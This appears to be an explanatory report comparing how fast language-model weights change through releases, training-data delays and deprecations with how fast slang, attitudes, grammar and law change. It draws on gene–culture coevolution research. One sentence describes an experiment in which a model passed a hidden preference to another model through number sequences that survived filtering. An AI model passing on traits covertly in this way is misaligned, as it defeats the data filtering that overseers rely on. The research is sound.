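# Differences in speed between AI model releases and cultural change, and their effects

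## What are the two systems, and how does each influence the other?

Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly from text that people have written. People then use these models for advice, drafts and company, and pick up words, facts and attitudes from them. Some of what people write afterwards becomes training data for later models, so human culture and LLMs influence each other in a loop. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training that normally stay fixed while the model is in use. The weights change in steps, when a developer releases a new version. Culture shifts a little all the time, with or without LLMs, and deployed models influence people every day.

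*Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) adopts a definition of culture as information that can affect behaviour and that people acquire from one another. A cultural trait is a word, belief, norm or practice of this kind whose prevalence researchers can measure. For about fifty years, biologists and anthropologists have studied how culture and genes influence each other, and their vocabulary can also describe how culture and AI models do so.

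### Genes and culture

The theory of gene–culture coevolution, also called dual inheritance theory, starts from the fact that people inherit both genes and culture. They get their genes from their parents at conception, but they learn culture throughout life from parents, friends, teachers and books. *Not by Selection Alone* (Kasser, Lala and colleagues, 2025) describes the two as separate inheritance systems with causal feedback between them. Genes affect which practices spread by shaping the senses, motives and mental biases with which people learn. Those practices then change the conditions in which people survive and have children, and so influence which gene variants spread.

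Kasser and colleagues quote the ecologist Daniel Janzen's strict definition of coevolution, in which one population changes in response to another and the second then responds to that change. They observe that work on genes and culture has often relaxed this requirement, and that gene frequencies also change through chance and migration. A change in one system is therefore not proof that it responded to the other, whether the systems are genes and culture or words and chatbots.

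The standard example is milk. Infants produce lactase, an enzyme that breaks down the milk sugar lactose, and most people stop producing it as they grow up. Some people carry a gene variant that keeps them producing it for life, a condition called lactase persistence. *Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe* (Evershed et al., 2022) traces the history of milk use through 6,899 animal-fat residues in pottery from 554 sites. Milk fat appears in north-western Anatolia in the seventh millennium BC, and the first farmers brought dairying into Europe. Ancient DNA indicates that most, if not all, of these farmers lacked the variant. The earliest carrier the paper lists lived around 4700–4600 BC, and the variant reached appreciable frequencies only by about 2000 BC, four or five thousand years after the first milk residues.

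Natural selection took so long because it works through births and deaths. Evershed and colleagues estimate the variant's overall advantage at 1.1–1.7% per generation of 28 years. At that rate, the ratio of the variant to its alternative doubles every 1,150 to 1,800 years.

The dates for the spread of the lactase persistence variant remain in dispute. *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians* (2024) dates the start of its rise to about 6,000 years ago, whereas *Leveraging ancient DNA to uncover signals of natural selection in Europe* (2024) places the rapid increase after the Iron Age. In *Palaeoproteomic and genetic insights into millennial-scale dairy consumption in Armenia*, Antonosyan, Hovhannisyan and colleagues (2026) rechecked a Ukrainian sample of about 4000 BC that earlier researchers had reported as the oldest case. That report rested on a single DNA read,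 which may have been an error, and the oldest carrier they could confirm lived between 3000 and 2000 BC. By any of these dates, dairying came first by thousands of years.

The reason the variant spread is less clear than textbooks suggest. Evershed and colleagues found that the amount of milk people used explains its rise no better than constant selection does. The genetic data were 689 times more probable if selection varied with swings in population size, their proxy for famine, than if it was constant, and 284 times more probable if it varied with settlement density, their proxy for disease. They propose that people without the variant drank milk anyway, mostly without harm, until hunger or infection made the resulting diarrhoea life-threatening. If they are right, milk drinking made the variant useful, but most of the selection for it came from famine and disease.

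Antonosyan and colleagues found milk proteins in the dental plaque of people who lived in Armenia from the second millennium BC onwards, but the genetic variant that lets adults digest lactose has a frequency of only about 6–8% in Armenians today. They suggest that Armenians fermented their milk, which removes much of the lactose. If so, a change in culture, the faster system, removed the selection pressure on genes, the slower one.

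### Weights in the place of genes

In the AI counterpart to gene-culture coevolution, model weights take the place of genes. Culture keeps its role, but AI now writes part of it, so people and models increasingly form what *Human–LLM Collaboration Is Transforming Complexity Metrics in Scientific Texts* (2026) calls a "mixed linguistic population". Two bodies of work describe this relationship, with different emphases.

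Brinkmann and colleagues use "machine culture" for culture that machines mediate or generate. In their account, culture evolves because traits vary, pass from person to person, and differ in how many people adopt them. They claim that intelligent machines now alter variation, transmission and selection. Image generators and game-playing programs add new traits, chatbots pass on what people have written, and recommender systems (the software that picks the next video or product) influence which traits people meet and from whom. People also influence the machines by choosing among them and correcting them.

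*Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) uses its title term for a process in which people and algorithms continuously influence each other. Its main example is recommender systems. Users' choices become training data, the trained system influences their next choices, and those choices are used in the next round of training. The paper also reviews a simulation by Ensign and colleagues in which such a loop goes wrong. A program sends police to the district with the highest predicted crime, the officers find crime there because that is where they were sent, and their reports raise the next prediction. Pedreschi and colleagues acknowledge that technology has always coevolved with society, but they think AI has magnified five features of the process. One is its speed, because developers can retrain a system with little human oversight. They also acknowledge that researchers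 do not know how often platforms retrain their recommenders, and so have mostly used data to check theoretical models of the loop instead of observing the loop directly.

*Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) applies the same idea to language models, using the metaphors of a mirror and an engine. Each generation of models captures the culture it was trained on more precisely than the last, while its outputs change the culture that the next generation will learn from. The paper gives this as a reason why forecasting culture becomes harder, but does not measure how much the outputs change culture.

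### The loop, step by step

Culture influences a model's weights mainly through pretraining. The model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, and a training program adjusts the weights to make the token people wrote more probable. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026), that model's training data included more than 10 trillion tokens of text, with web pages the company had collected from about 2018 to December 2025. Such a corpus mixes many years of culture, and the newest habits make up only a small part of it.

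Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. People write example answers, or compare answers and mark the better one, and further training makes the model more likely to answer in similar ways. Brinkmann and colleagues liken the raters to teachers who select among a student's solutions, and warn that the method can produce behaviour that no developer intended, such as exaggerated political views. Developers also write rules. Anthropic (2026) says on its Transparency Hub that it post-trains Claude towards the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution. Raters' tastes and a company's written principles are also part of culture, but they come from a small and unrepresentative group.

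People also influence models through records of how they use them. OpenAI drew on data from people who use products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to their privacy settings, and Anthropic lists among its sources feedback, bug reports and conversations that users have allowed it to train on. Models can also influence other models directly. OpenAI used GPT-5.4 to generate part of GPT-5.5's training data. Guilbeault and colleagues cite an experiment by Cloud and colleagues in which one model passed a preference to another through sequences of numbers alone, even after heavy filtering.

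In the other direction, model weights influence culture when people take a model's advice, send or publish text it drafted, or imitate what they have seen it do. Advice can influence people without their noticing. Guilbeault and colleagues report a study by Glickman and Sharot in which small errors of judgement grew over repeated exchanges with an AI system, and participants did not realise how much of the shift came from it. Drafted text reflects the model's habits, and *Human–LLM Collaboration* reports broad agreement among studies that AI-generated text has a smaller vocabulary and more repetition than human writing.

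The clearest case of people imitating an AI comes from the board game Go, though the program, AlphaGo, is not a language model. Brinkmann and colleagues show that the quality of professional players' decisions barely improved from 1950 to 2016, then rose abruptly after AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Players copied some of its moves. They also began to invent moves that neither earlier players nor AlphaGo had made, so people's response to a model can go beyond copying it.

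Suppose, for example, that raters like answers that begin with a one-line summary. Post-training makes a model write that way, office workers paste its answers into their reports, and colleagues who never use a chatbot adopt the format because reports now look like that. When a developer next collects web text to train on, the format has become more common in it. Brinkmann and colleagues consider training on such mixed human and machine content inevitable.

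### What changes the weights, and what does not

Pretraining and post-training change the weights. Much of what a user sees in a finished product does not. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation. Retrieval means that software searches the web or a collection of documents and puts what it finds into the model's input. Memory, in most chatbots, is a store of notes from earlier conversations that the software inserts in the same way. All of these alter what the model reads, and the weights stay as they were. (Systems that do update their weights while in use belong under continual learning.)

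A system prompt can still have a large effect. Anthropic tested how often Claude Sonnet 5.5 acknowledges opposing political views. It did so 41.4% of the time with no added instructions and 60.2% of the time on claude.ai, where a system prompt asks for even-handedness. The previous version, Sonnet 5, scored 45.7% without instructions, so the system prompt made more difference on this measure than the new weights did. The new weights had a much larger effect on another measure, whether the model treats paired requests from opposite sides equally well. The score without instructions rose from 86.2% to 97.9%, and the system prompt added only about one point. Prompts and retrieval work somewhat like fermentation in Armenia. They let a product keep up with its surroundings while the weights, the slower store of information, stay the same, but only for behaviour that instructions or documents can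 change.

Product names don't reliably show whether a model's weights have changed. In this report, a version is any set of weights that a developer releases for use, including one that only refines an existing model. A base-model generation is a newly pretrained model, from which a developer may make several versions. OpenAI states that GPT-5.5 is not a modification of a prior model and that the same training disclosures will cover later releases in its lifecycle, so GPT-5.5 began a new generation. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as separate products with different safeguards, but they are one version because they have the same weights. The distinction between versions and generations matters to the loop because a refined version may behave in new ways while still relying on old knowledge of the world, which only new training data can update.

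### Where the analogy breaks

No gene has ever been edited by a cheese recipe. Dairying could affect genes only by changing who survived, whereas training writes culture into weights directly. The economists Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao work out what this does to speed in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026). In their model, individuals choose an action with probability *f*, the action succeeds with probability *p*, and a lineage grows fastest over the long run when *f* = *p*. The growth it loses by being out of step is

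*p* log(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*)),

which is close to (*f* − *p*)²/2*p*(1 − *p*) when the gap is small. With *p* at 0.5, an *f* of 0.4 costs 0.020 per generation and an *f* of 0.3 costs 0.087, so twice the gap does about four times the damage. Under natural selection alone, recovery after the environment changes can take arbitrarily long if well-adapted individuals are rare at the start. If individuals can learn and pass on what they learned, that dependence disappears. Training on culture resembles this second process, named after the biologist Lamarck, and there is little reason to expect weights to need anything like the millennia that the milk variant took.

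Random mutation, which supplies the variation in biological evolution, is nearly useless for evolving language models. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) reports that in experiments with small models, mutating the weights broke the models' ability to reproduce. It proposes copying the weights and training the copy on an inherited, varied body of text. New generations of base models differ even more from biological offspring. Pretraining normally starts from random weights, so a new generation need not inherit any weights from its predecessor, and what it does inherit comes through text.

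A developer can also replace an AI model abruptly, by switching the weights behind a service for all its users in a day. In contrast, people with and without the gene variant for digesting milk as adults lived side by side for thousands of years while the proportions shifted. Copies with the same weights also have the same faults, which *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) treats as the characteristic risk of a line of AI models. Full replacement is the extreme case, though, since Anthropic offers large and small Claude models at the same time and doesn't release them all together.

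Developers also choose what to change. They filter the training text, write the rules and decide which test results are good enough for release, so they may deliberately move a model's weights away from prevailing culture or keep them behind it. This process is closer to selective breeding than to natural selection. Deliberate choices can still produce bad results, because according to *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, when the standard of evaluation is wrong, a more extensive search only brings the system to the wrong behaviour sooner.

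Finally, models from several developers influence culture at once, and they differ in training data and release date. Brinkmann and colleagues note that people choose among them by cost, usefulness and other properties, which is a form of selection. The mix of models in use can therefore change between releases, even when no developer has changed a model's weights. The researchers also think the market might shrink to a few dominant models, in which case each release would affect culture more strongly.

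AI models and culture each store information and influence how the other changes. The analogy still holds in that the two change at different rates, though it takes measurement to establish which is slower. Feedback between them does not by itself determine the outcome. In the simple dynamical model in *Human-AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (2026), the same feedback loop leads to improvement, equilibrium or decline, depending on how heavily people rely on AI.

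Leadership: which side changes first, and which holds a position long enough for the other to adapt to it?

Mismatch: how far does the culture that a model reflects fall behind the culture in which people use it?

Can the delay between a cultural change and the models' response to it make the two sides oscillate, repeatedly overshooting instead of settling?

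## How fast do model weights and human culture each change?

People began dairying thousands of years before the genes for digesting milk in adulthood became common. The analogy suggests that model weights, which stay fixed between releases, should also change more slowly than the culture around them. Developers publish enough dates to test this. The release interval, T, is the time between successive versions from the same developer. The data delay, D, is the time between the newest training data and the release of the model trained on them. The speed of cultural change is harder to measure, because hashtags change thousands of times faster than verb endings.

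### Release intervals

OpenAI's *Changelog* lists the date each model became available through the company's API, which other firms' software uses to access the models. OpenAI added GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and had added GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.4, 5.5, 5.6 and GPT-6 Astra by 3 September 2026. The release tracker endoflife.date lists GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. The seven gaps between these releases range from 28 to 98 days and average 67. These are only OpenAI's leading general models, and including smaller and specialised ones, such as GPT-6.1 Sol or the coding models, would shorten the average.

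People who use ChatGPT directly get new models more often than that. OpenAI gives software developers a pointer to whichever chat model ChatGPT currently uses, and it redirected or updated that pointer eight times between 10 February and 7 October 2026, about once every five weeks. Some other entries in the changelog describe updates that did not change the weights. In February 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster for API customers and said the weights had not changed.

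Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page lists the earliest date the company might retire each model. For Claude Fable 5, that date is exactly a year after release. The release months on Anthropic's Transparency Hub fit the same rule for the other models. If it holds, five versions of Claude Opus came out between 5 February and 22 September 2026, on average 57 days apart. The cheaper Sonnet models came out about every four months. For Haiku, the smallest Claude, almost a year passed between versions 4.5 and 5.5.

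Google's releases have been less regular. It launched Gemini 3 Pro in preview in November 2025 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 93 days later, but its next top model, Gemini 4 Argon, took another 236 days. In the meantime, Google released its faster Flash models more and more often. The gaps between Gemini 3, 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash were 153, 63, 23 and 20 days.

For a leading model, T is now about two months, though it ranges from three weeks to a year depending on the product. A release can change a model's behaviour but doesn't guarantee that any particular behaviour will change. Updates can also be much more frequent. At least one coding product has issued new checkpoints (saved sets of weights) about every five hours, a form of continual learning.

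### How long old versions stay in use

Developers rarely withdraw a model as soon as they release its successor. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before it shuts down a generally available model, unless safety or legal concerns require faster action. It plans to remove GPT-5 and the reasoning model o3 from its API on 11 December 2026, 16 months after GPT-5's release and almost 20 after o3's. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. It retired Claude Opus 4.1 exactly a year after release, and its *Adapting to new model personas after deprecations* says deprecation has usually begun after about a year.

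Models stay in service much longer than the gap between releases (T), so several generations overlap. Dividing the time in service by T gives the approximate number in use at once. For Opus, 13 months divided by 57 days gives about seven versions. Anthropic lists five active Opus versions and a sixth, Opus 4.5, that customers can still use until January 2027. Weights of different ages therefore influence culture at the same time, and the mixture changes more smoothly than the release dates suggest.

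AI companies also retire models from chat products and APIs on different schedules. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but kept it in the API, where its August 2024 snapshot is due to run until January 2027. Companies that built GPT-4o into their software should therefore have it for nearly a year longer than people who used it in ChatGPT.

Google has made some much quicker switches. It shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview after 111 days and pointed the old name at Gemini 3.1 Pro. In May 2026, Google had announced no retirement date for the newly released Gemini 3.5 Flash, but by 8 October it was automatically redirecting that model's requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash. It redirected requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to another model after 56 days. These redirects could change the weights behind a business's product without the business changing its code.

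### Data delay

Developers state a knowledge cutoff, the date of the newest training data, for most models. OpenAI's *GPT-5* page gives 30 September 2024, ten months before that model's release. Koog's *GPT5_1*, a documentation page for third-party software, gives the same cutoff for GPT-5.1, which came out more than 13 months after that date. The delay then dropped to about three and a half months for GPT-5.2 and four for GPT-6 Astra, based on the cutoffs of 31 August 2025 in OpenAI's *GPT-5.2* page and 30 April 2026 in its *GPT-6 Astra* page.

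Anthropic's delays have been similarly short. Its *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives a cutoff of January 2026 for Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Measured from the end of that month, the delay was two and a half months for Opus 4.7, nearly four for Opus 4.8 and just over four for Fable 5. By contrast, Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* page gives a cutoff of January 2025 for a model released in February 2026, a delay of more than a year.

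The table below gives T, D and time in service for six models. If a developer states only the month of the cutoff, D runs from the end of that month.

| Model | Released | Time to the next version in its line (T) | Data delay (D) | Time in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 98 days | 10 months | 16 months |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 Nov 2025 | 28 days | 13 months | 17 months (scheduled) |
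| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 | 141 days | 2 months | 14 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | 73 days | 3 months | 14 months (scheduled) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | 84 days | 4 months | at least 12 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 18 Nov 2025 | 93 days | 10 months | under 4 months |

A cutoff marks the date of the newest training data but is a poor guide to how much of that data a model has seen. Anthropic therefore distinguishes the end of a model's training data from its "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date through which its knowledge is extensive and dependable. For Fable 5, both dates are January 2026. For Sonnet 4.5, the reliable cutoff was January 2025, six months before the data ended, and measuring from that date would raise D from two months to eight.

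Developers also update training data less often than they release new versions. Anthropic gives August 2025 as the cutoff for both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and Sonnet 4.6 has the same cutoff. The first generally available Claude model with later data was Opus 4.7, released on 16 April 2026. A word coined at the start of September 2025 therefore took seven and a half months to reach a generally available Claude model through training, while a word coined at the end of January 2026 took only two and a half. In general, the shortest delay is the time from a model's cutoff to its release, and the longest is that time plus the gap between successive cutoffs. The longest delay is much greater for OpenAI's main GPT models, because GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 shared a cutoff. A word coined in October 2024 could not appear in their training data until GPT-5.2, 14 months later.

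### Versions and base models

New version numbers can make a model family look newer than it is, because a developer can build several versions on one pretrained base. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that OpenAI had used GPT-4o's base for the reasoning models o1 and o3 and then for the GPT-5 series. In *TPUv7* (2025), the firm wrote that OpenAI had not completed a full-scale pretraining run for a widely deployed new frontier model since GPT-4o, released in May 2024.

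OpenAI has not confirmed this, and the models' training-data cutoffs don't settle it. GPT-4o and o1 both had data up to about October 2023, which fits a shared base. The cutoffs of o3 and GPT-5 are later (June 2024 and September 2024), but these models could still share that base, because a developer can continue training an existing base on newer text. For example, OpenAI's ChatGPT release notes for 29 January 2025 describe an update that moved GPT-4o's cutoff from November 2023 to June 2024. The report is therefore plausible, at least up to GPT-5.1. GPT-4.5 was an exception, since OpenAI called it its largest chat model yet, but the company released it only as a research preview and announced its deprecation 46 days later.

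If SemiAnalysis is right, OpenAI was still building new versions on the GPT-4o base 18 months after its first release, and that base will remain in the API until GPT-5.1 shuts down in April 2027. The next base that OpenAI has identified as new is GPT-5.5's, released in April 2026. GPT-5.2 may also have had a new base, since its training data end 11 months later than GPT-5.1's. These dates put the interval between OpenAI's base models at 19 to 23 months, about nine times its current interval between versions.

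A shared knowledge cutoff is weak evidence that two models share a base model. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists June 2026, apparently as the knowledge cutoff, for Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Fable 5.1 costs a hundred times as much per input token as the lowest price for Haiku 5.5. Models that far apart in price probably differ in size, so they are unlikely to share a base, even if Anthropic trained them on much the same text. The evidence for a shared base is stronger for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, which both have a January 2025 cutoff. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) also describes the later model as the next iteration in the Gemini 3 series.

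Post-training can change a model's tone with each version, but some habits of the base model may last until developers replace it, which they do less often.

### Counting releases across developers

News coverage often gives the impression of a new model every week or two. Counts of this kind pool several developers, and pooling shortens the interval even when nobody has sped up. If developers release at average intervals T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, their rates add:

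1/T(pooled) = 1/T₁ + 1/T₂ + 1/T₃ + …

For example, OpenAI's interval is 67 days and Anthropic's is 57 for Opus. Google released a top or Flash model every 47 days on average between February and October 2026. The formula then gives a pooled interval of about 19 days, which matches a direct count of 16 such releases from the three companies between 5 February and 17 November. The pooled interval would be shorter if it included every Sonnet, Haiku and Fable, or developers in China.

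A pooled interval measures how often something new enters the culture from any source, not how quickly one model catches up. Someone who uses only Claude Opus gets nothing from a Gemini release, and Anthropic can correct an outdated habit in Opus only by releasing new weights. Pooled averages also hide clusters of releases. Claude Fable 5.1, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Astra came out on 1, 2 and 3 September 2026, and users of all three services then waited weeks for another new model.

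### How to measure the speed of culture

Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, made the first systematic comparison of cultural and biological speeds. He collected 573 rates of change from the archaeological record, covering 32 measurements such as the length of arrowheads, the thickness of pots and the bore of clay pipe stems. He compared them with 503 rates for the bodies of living and fossil animals. His unit was the darwin, which expresses proportional change per million years:

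rate = |ln *x*₂ − ln *x*₁| / Δ*t*

Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the average sizes at the start and end, and Δ*t* is the time between them in millions of years. If arrowheads lengthen from 40 to 42 millimetres in a century, the rate is about 490 darwins.

The raw averages were 4,709 darwins for culture and 3,187 for biology, but these are misleading because measured rates fall as the measuring interval lengthens. Over a long period, changes in opposite directions cancel out. Many traits also stop changing once they reach a size that works, so measuring them for longer lowers their average rate. In Perreault's fitted model, a tenfold increase in the interval cuts the measured cultural rate to about a quarter. Cultural change in recent centuries looks so fast partly because archaeologists can date recent objects more precisely and so measure them over shorter intervals.

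After correcting for the interval, Perreault still found that culture changes faster, by a margin that grows with time. Over one month, both change by about 1%. Over a year, a typical artefact changes by 2.2% and a typical animal trait by about 1.4%, so culture is one and a half times as fast. Over a thousand years, the figures are 42% and 6%, and culture's rate is nearly six times as high. Culture's lead is much larger when change is measured per generation instead of per year, because many animals in the sample breed far faster than people.

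The same correction matters when comparing culture with AI models. Culture measured over thirty years can look slow next to a two-month release interval just because the thirty-year average hides reversals. Perreault's fit also implies that halving T would reduce the cultural change between releases by only about a quarter. Words and opinions may not change the way pots and arrowheads do, so the exact fraction means little, but the principle should hold for any trait that fluctuates.

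*The pace of modern culture* (2020), by Ben Lambert and colleagues, compares changes in pop songs, novels, medical articles and cars over years and decades with changes in wild animal populations. Modern culture evolved at rates comparable to those of many of the animals. Many of the cultural traits behaved as if held near a slowly moving optimum. The researchers suggest that audiences and buyers tire of the familiar but reject what is too strange.

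The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The gap Perreault found between rates of cultural and biological change is small over intervals of about a year, and Lambert and colleagues used recent series with roughly that resolution. Together, the studies suggest that most cultural traits change modestly from year to year, even in industries that depend on novelty. Culture differs from biology in that small changes in one direction accumulate further.

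### Slang, attitudes and grammar

Online attention is among the fastest-changing parts of culture that anyone has measured. Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues, in *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention* (2019), found that a hashtag stayed among Twitter's 50 most popular for an average of 17.5 hours in 2013 and 11.9 hours in 2016. Most such bursts of attention end before any developer could collect the text.

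New words take longer. *Analyzing lexical emergence in Modern American English online* (2017), by Jack Grieve, Andrea Nini and Diansheng Guo, identifies 29 words that started out very rare and rose quickly in several billion words of American tweets from October 2013 to November 2014. A slang word can thus go from obscurity to wide use in about a year, but very few do. Established vocabulary changes far less in the same time.

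Attitudes usually take decades to change. Gallup polls found that 27% of Americans supported legal recognition of same-sex marriage in 1996 and 71% in 2023. People often cite this as an unusually rapid change, but it averaged 1.6 percentage points a year, or about 0.3 points per two-month release interval. An ordinary poll, with a margin of error of three or four points, could not detect a shift that small. Support then fell to 68% by 2025, and long averages hide such reversals. Approval of marriage between Black and white people rose more slowly, from 4% in 1958 to 94% in 2021.

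Grammar changes even more slowly. In *Quantifying the evolutionary dynamics of language* (2007), Erez Lieberman and colleagues tracked 177 verbs that were irregular in Old English. Ninety-eight are still irregular today. The other 79 adopted the regular *-ed* ending over about 1,200 years, an average of one every 15 years. For example, "helped" replaced "holp" as the past tense of "help". A verb that people use a hundred times less often than another becomes regular about ten times as fast.

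### Cultural lag

In *Social Change* (1922), the sociologist William Ogburn argued that technology usually changes first and that the customs, laws and beliefs that must adapt to it trail behind, a delay he called cultural lag. This is the opposite of the premise that model weights change more slowly than culture. One of his main examples was industrial accidents. By about 1870, American factories had filled with dangerous machinery, but the law still generally required injured workers to prove that their employer was at fault. States began to pass lasting compensation laws only around 1910.

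Ogburn's thesis concerns how society adapts to new technology, which is a different kind of cultural change from the slang and opinions above. People have yet to settle how to use models, when to disclose their use, or who is liable for their mistakes, even though a model can already be out of date about new words. Anthropic's advice on adapting to new model personas is a small current example. Anthropic offers it because some users become attached to the manner of a particular Claude model, and the company replaces models faster than those users would like.

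Ogburn's theory has known weaknesses. Calling a law or custom late requires first deciding that it was the proper adjustment, and values can also drive technology. Ogburn later allowed that either part of culture might change first. Still, the forty-year lag he gave for compensation laws is about 240 times the current interval between releases of leading models, so there is little doubt that models change before norms of this kind do.

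### Which side is slower?

Whether model weights or human culture changes faster depends on the trait. Weights are slower for anything that depends on new text and changes within months. For attitudes, grammar and law, weights can now change much faster than the public does. Claude Sonnet's score for treating opposing political requests equally rose by almost 12 points between versions released 90 days apart. National opinion in Gallup polls seldom moves that far in less than several years, though the polls and the score measure different things.

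The table below compares how fast each trait changes with how fast the models do. New model versions come out about two months apart, and new text takes two and a half to seven and a half months to reach a generally available Claude model. "Weights faster" means that a developer could change the model's behaviour sooner than the public would change, even if the developer chooses not to.

| Cultural trait | Measured speed | Comparison |
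|---|---|---|
| Popular hashtag | Leaves the top 50 in about 12 hours | Weights much slower |
| Successful new slang word | Becomes common within about a year | Weights slower by some months |
| Size and shape of artefacts | About 2% in a year, 42% in 1,000 years | Weights faster |
| Support for same-sex marriage in the US | 1.6 points a year, 1996–2023 | Weights faster |
| Laws adapting to a new technology | About 40 years in Ogburn's example | Weights much faster |
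| Irregular verbs becoming regular | One of 177 every 15 years | Weights much faster |

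## Which cultural changes last long enough for the slower system to absorb?

Model weights change more slowly than slang and faster than attitudes, grammar or law. A slow system can absorb a change only if the change lasts until the system catches up, so whether the weights can usefully hold a cultural trait depends on how long the trait lasts. Researchers who study the origins of language have long debated the same question about genes, which they call the moving-target problem.

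### The moving-target argument

Nick Chater, Florencia Reali and Morten Christiansen set out the argument in *Restrictions on biological adaptation in language evolution* (2009). Some linguists hold that people are born with abstract grammatical principles, such as those behind agreement between a verb and its subject. These principles look arbitrary because a different rule would often work equally well for communication. One proposed origin is the Baldwin effect, in which people first learn a trait, those who learn it fastest leave more children, and the trait becomes innate over many generations.

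Chater and colleagues object that this works only if the trait stays stable. Linguistic conventions change much faster than genes, so by the time selection had favoured a gene suited to one convention, speakers would have adopted another. They conclude that natural selection cannot have built arbitrary rules of grammar into the brain, and that languages adapted to the brain instead.

*How Culture and Biology Interact to Shape Language and the Language Faculty* (Smith, 2018) describes the simulation behind the argument. A linguistic feature has two variants, L+ and L−. The gene that affects how people learn the feature has three variants. G+ makes L+ easy to learn and L− hard, G− does the opposite, and G? favours neither. Each learner guesses until the guess matches the language, and the fastest learners reproduce.

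Suppose a biased learner guesses the favoured variant with probability *p*. The average number of guesses is 1/*p* if the language has that variant and 1/(1 − *p*) if it has the other. A neutral learner needs two guesses either way. With *p* at 0.95, the biased learner needs 1.05 guesses or 20, so the bias saves about one guess when it suits the language and costs 18 when it doesn't. If the language has the favoured variant for a fraction *q* of the time, the bias speeds learning on average only when

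*q*/*p* + (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*) < 2,

which simplifies to *q* > *p*. A 95% bias therefore pays only if the language matches it more than 95% of the time. This is a guide and not an exact threshold, because the simulation selects the fastest learners in each generation instead of averaging over many.

In an earlier version of the simulation, described in *The Baldwin Effect Works for Functional, but Not Arbitrary, Features of Language*, Christiansen, Reali and Chater began with 100 learners, a language of 20 features and a 1% mutation rate. When the language never changed, more than 95% of the best learners' genes matched it after 51 generations. With other settings this took between 23 and 1,045 generations, but it always happened. The researchers then let the language change at random at ten times the mutation rate, while the learners' genes also influenced some of the change. The genes came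 to match the language only if they determined at least half the direction of its change, and even then it took 835 generations.

Innate biases for features that improve communication did evolve in a second simulation by Christiansen and colleagues, which selected learners by how well they communicated and kept a similar amount of random disturbance. The biases evolved within 33 to 269 generations, even when the first generation had none. A useful feature keeps its advantage from one generation to the next, which gives selection a stable target. Dairying gave selection on the lactase gene a similarly stable target.

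### When a stable language speeds up

In *The Biological Origin of Linguistic Diversity* (2012), Baronchelli, Chater and colleagues used a similar simulation to ask why any child can learn any language, even though some populations have lived apart for at least 40,000 years. Each of the simulated language's 20 features has a set probability of flipping in each generation. After 500 or 1,000 generations, the population splits into two groups that evolve separately.

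When linguistic features rarely changed, each group's genes adapted to its own language, and the groups became genetically different. Above a critical rate of change, neutral genes took over in both groups, which stayed genetically similar while their languages diverged. Only the second outcome resembles the real world, where people have a similar ability to learn languages even though the languages themselves differ greatly.

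Neutral genes also came to dominate in a slowly changing language if people often had to learn the other group's language, so differences between communities had the same effect as rapid change. This is relevant to AI models because a model serves many communities with the same weights.

The last runs tested whether genes could adapt to early language if it hardly changed at first and sped up later. Baronchelli and colleagues began with a fixed language and steadily raised each feature's probability of flipping from 0 to 10% per generation over 2,000 generations, with the split halfway through. The genes first adapted to the stable language. As the language sped up, neutral variants spread, continuing in both groups after the split until they had undone the earlier adaptation. A slow system can therefore lose a trait it has already absorbed. In these runs, a flexible capacity to learn whichever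 language people spoke replaced the lost trait.

### Can selection follow a moving target?

*Adaptation to moving targets* (2008) had already rejected an earlier form of the argument. It accepts that languages have largely adapted to the brain, but argues that some things can adapt to a moving target.

*An integrated model of gene-culture coevolution of language mediated by phenotypic plasticity* (Azumagakito, Suzuki and Arita, 2018) summarises more detailed reasons given by Szabolcs Számadó and Eörs Szathmáry. Selection can work quickly in a population with enough variation. By one estimate, human genes have evolved more than 100 times faster over the past 40,000 years than during most of human evolution. Languages may also have changed more slowly in the past, since the rate depends on the number of speakers and on how often they use a word. Számadó and Szathmáry add that evolution can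 produce systems for coping with fast change, such as the immune system. That last point supports Chater's position as much as theirs, because a general system for tracking change is close to the flexible learner that won in the simulations.

Azumagakito and colleagues built a model that adds learning within a lifetime. Each of its 2,000 simulated people is born suited to one point on a scale from less to more expressive languages. They can learn other languages within a certain distance of that point, but learning puts them at a disadvantage. Conversation pulls a language towards the innate abilities of its speakers. Over 10,000 generations, innate abilities and languages changed in cycles. While everyone could communicate, innate abilities drifted apart. A few people suited to more expressive languages then took over the population, and the languages became more expressive too.

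Language changed faster than genes in this model, but its lead shrank over longer intervals because many of its changes cancelled out. The researchers measured influence with transfer entropy, which is how much the past of one series improves predictions of another beyond those based on the second series' own past. Over intervals of 10 to 110 generations, language influenced genes less than genes influenced language, but over longer intervals the two influences were about equal. Genes could adapt to the long-term trend in language but not to its short-term fluctuations.

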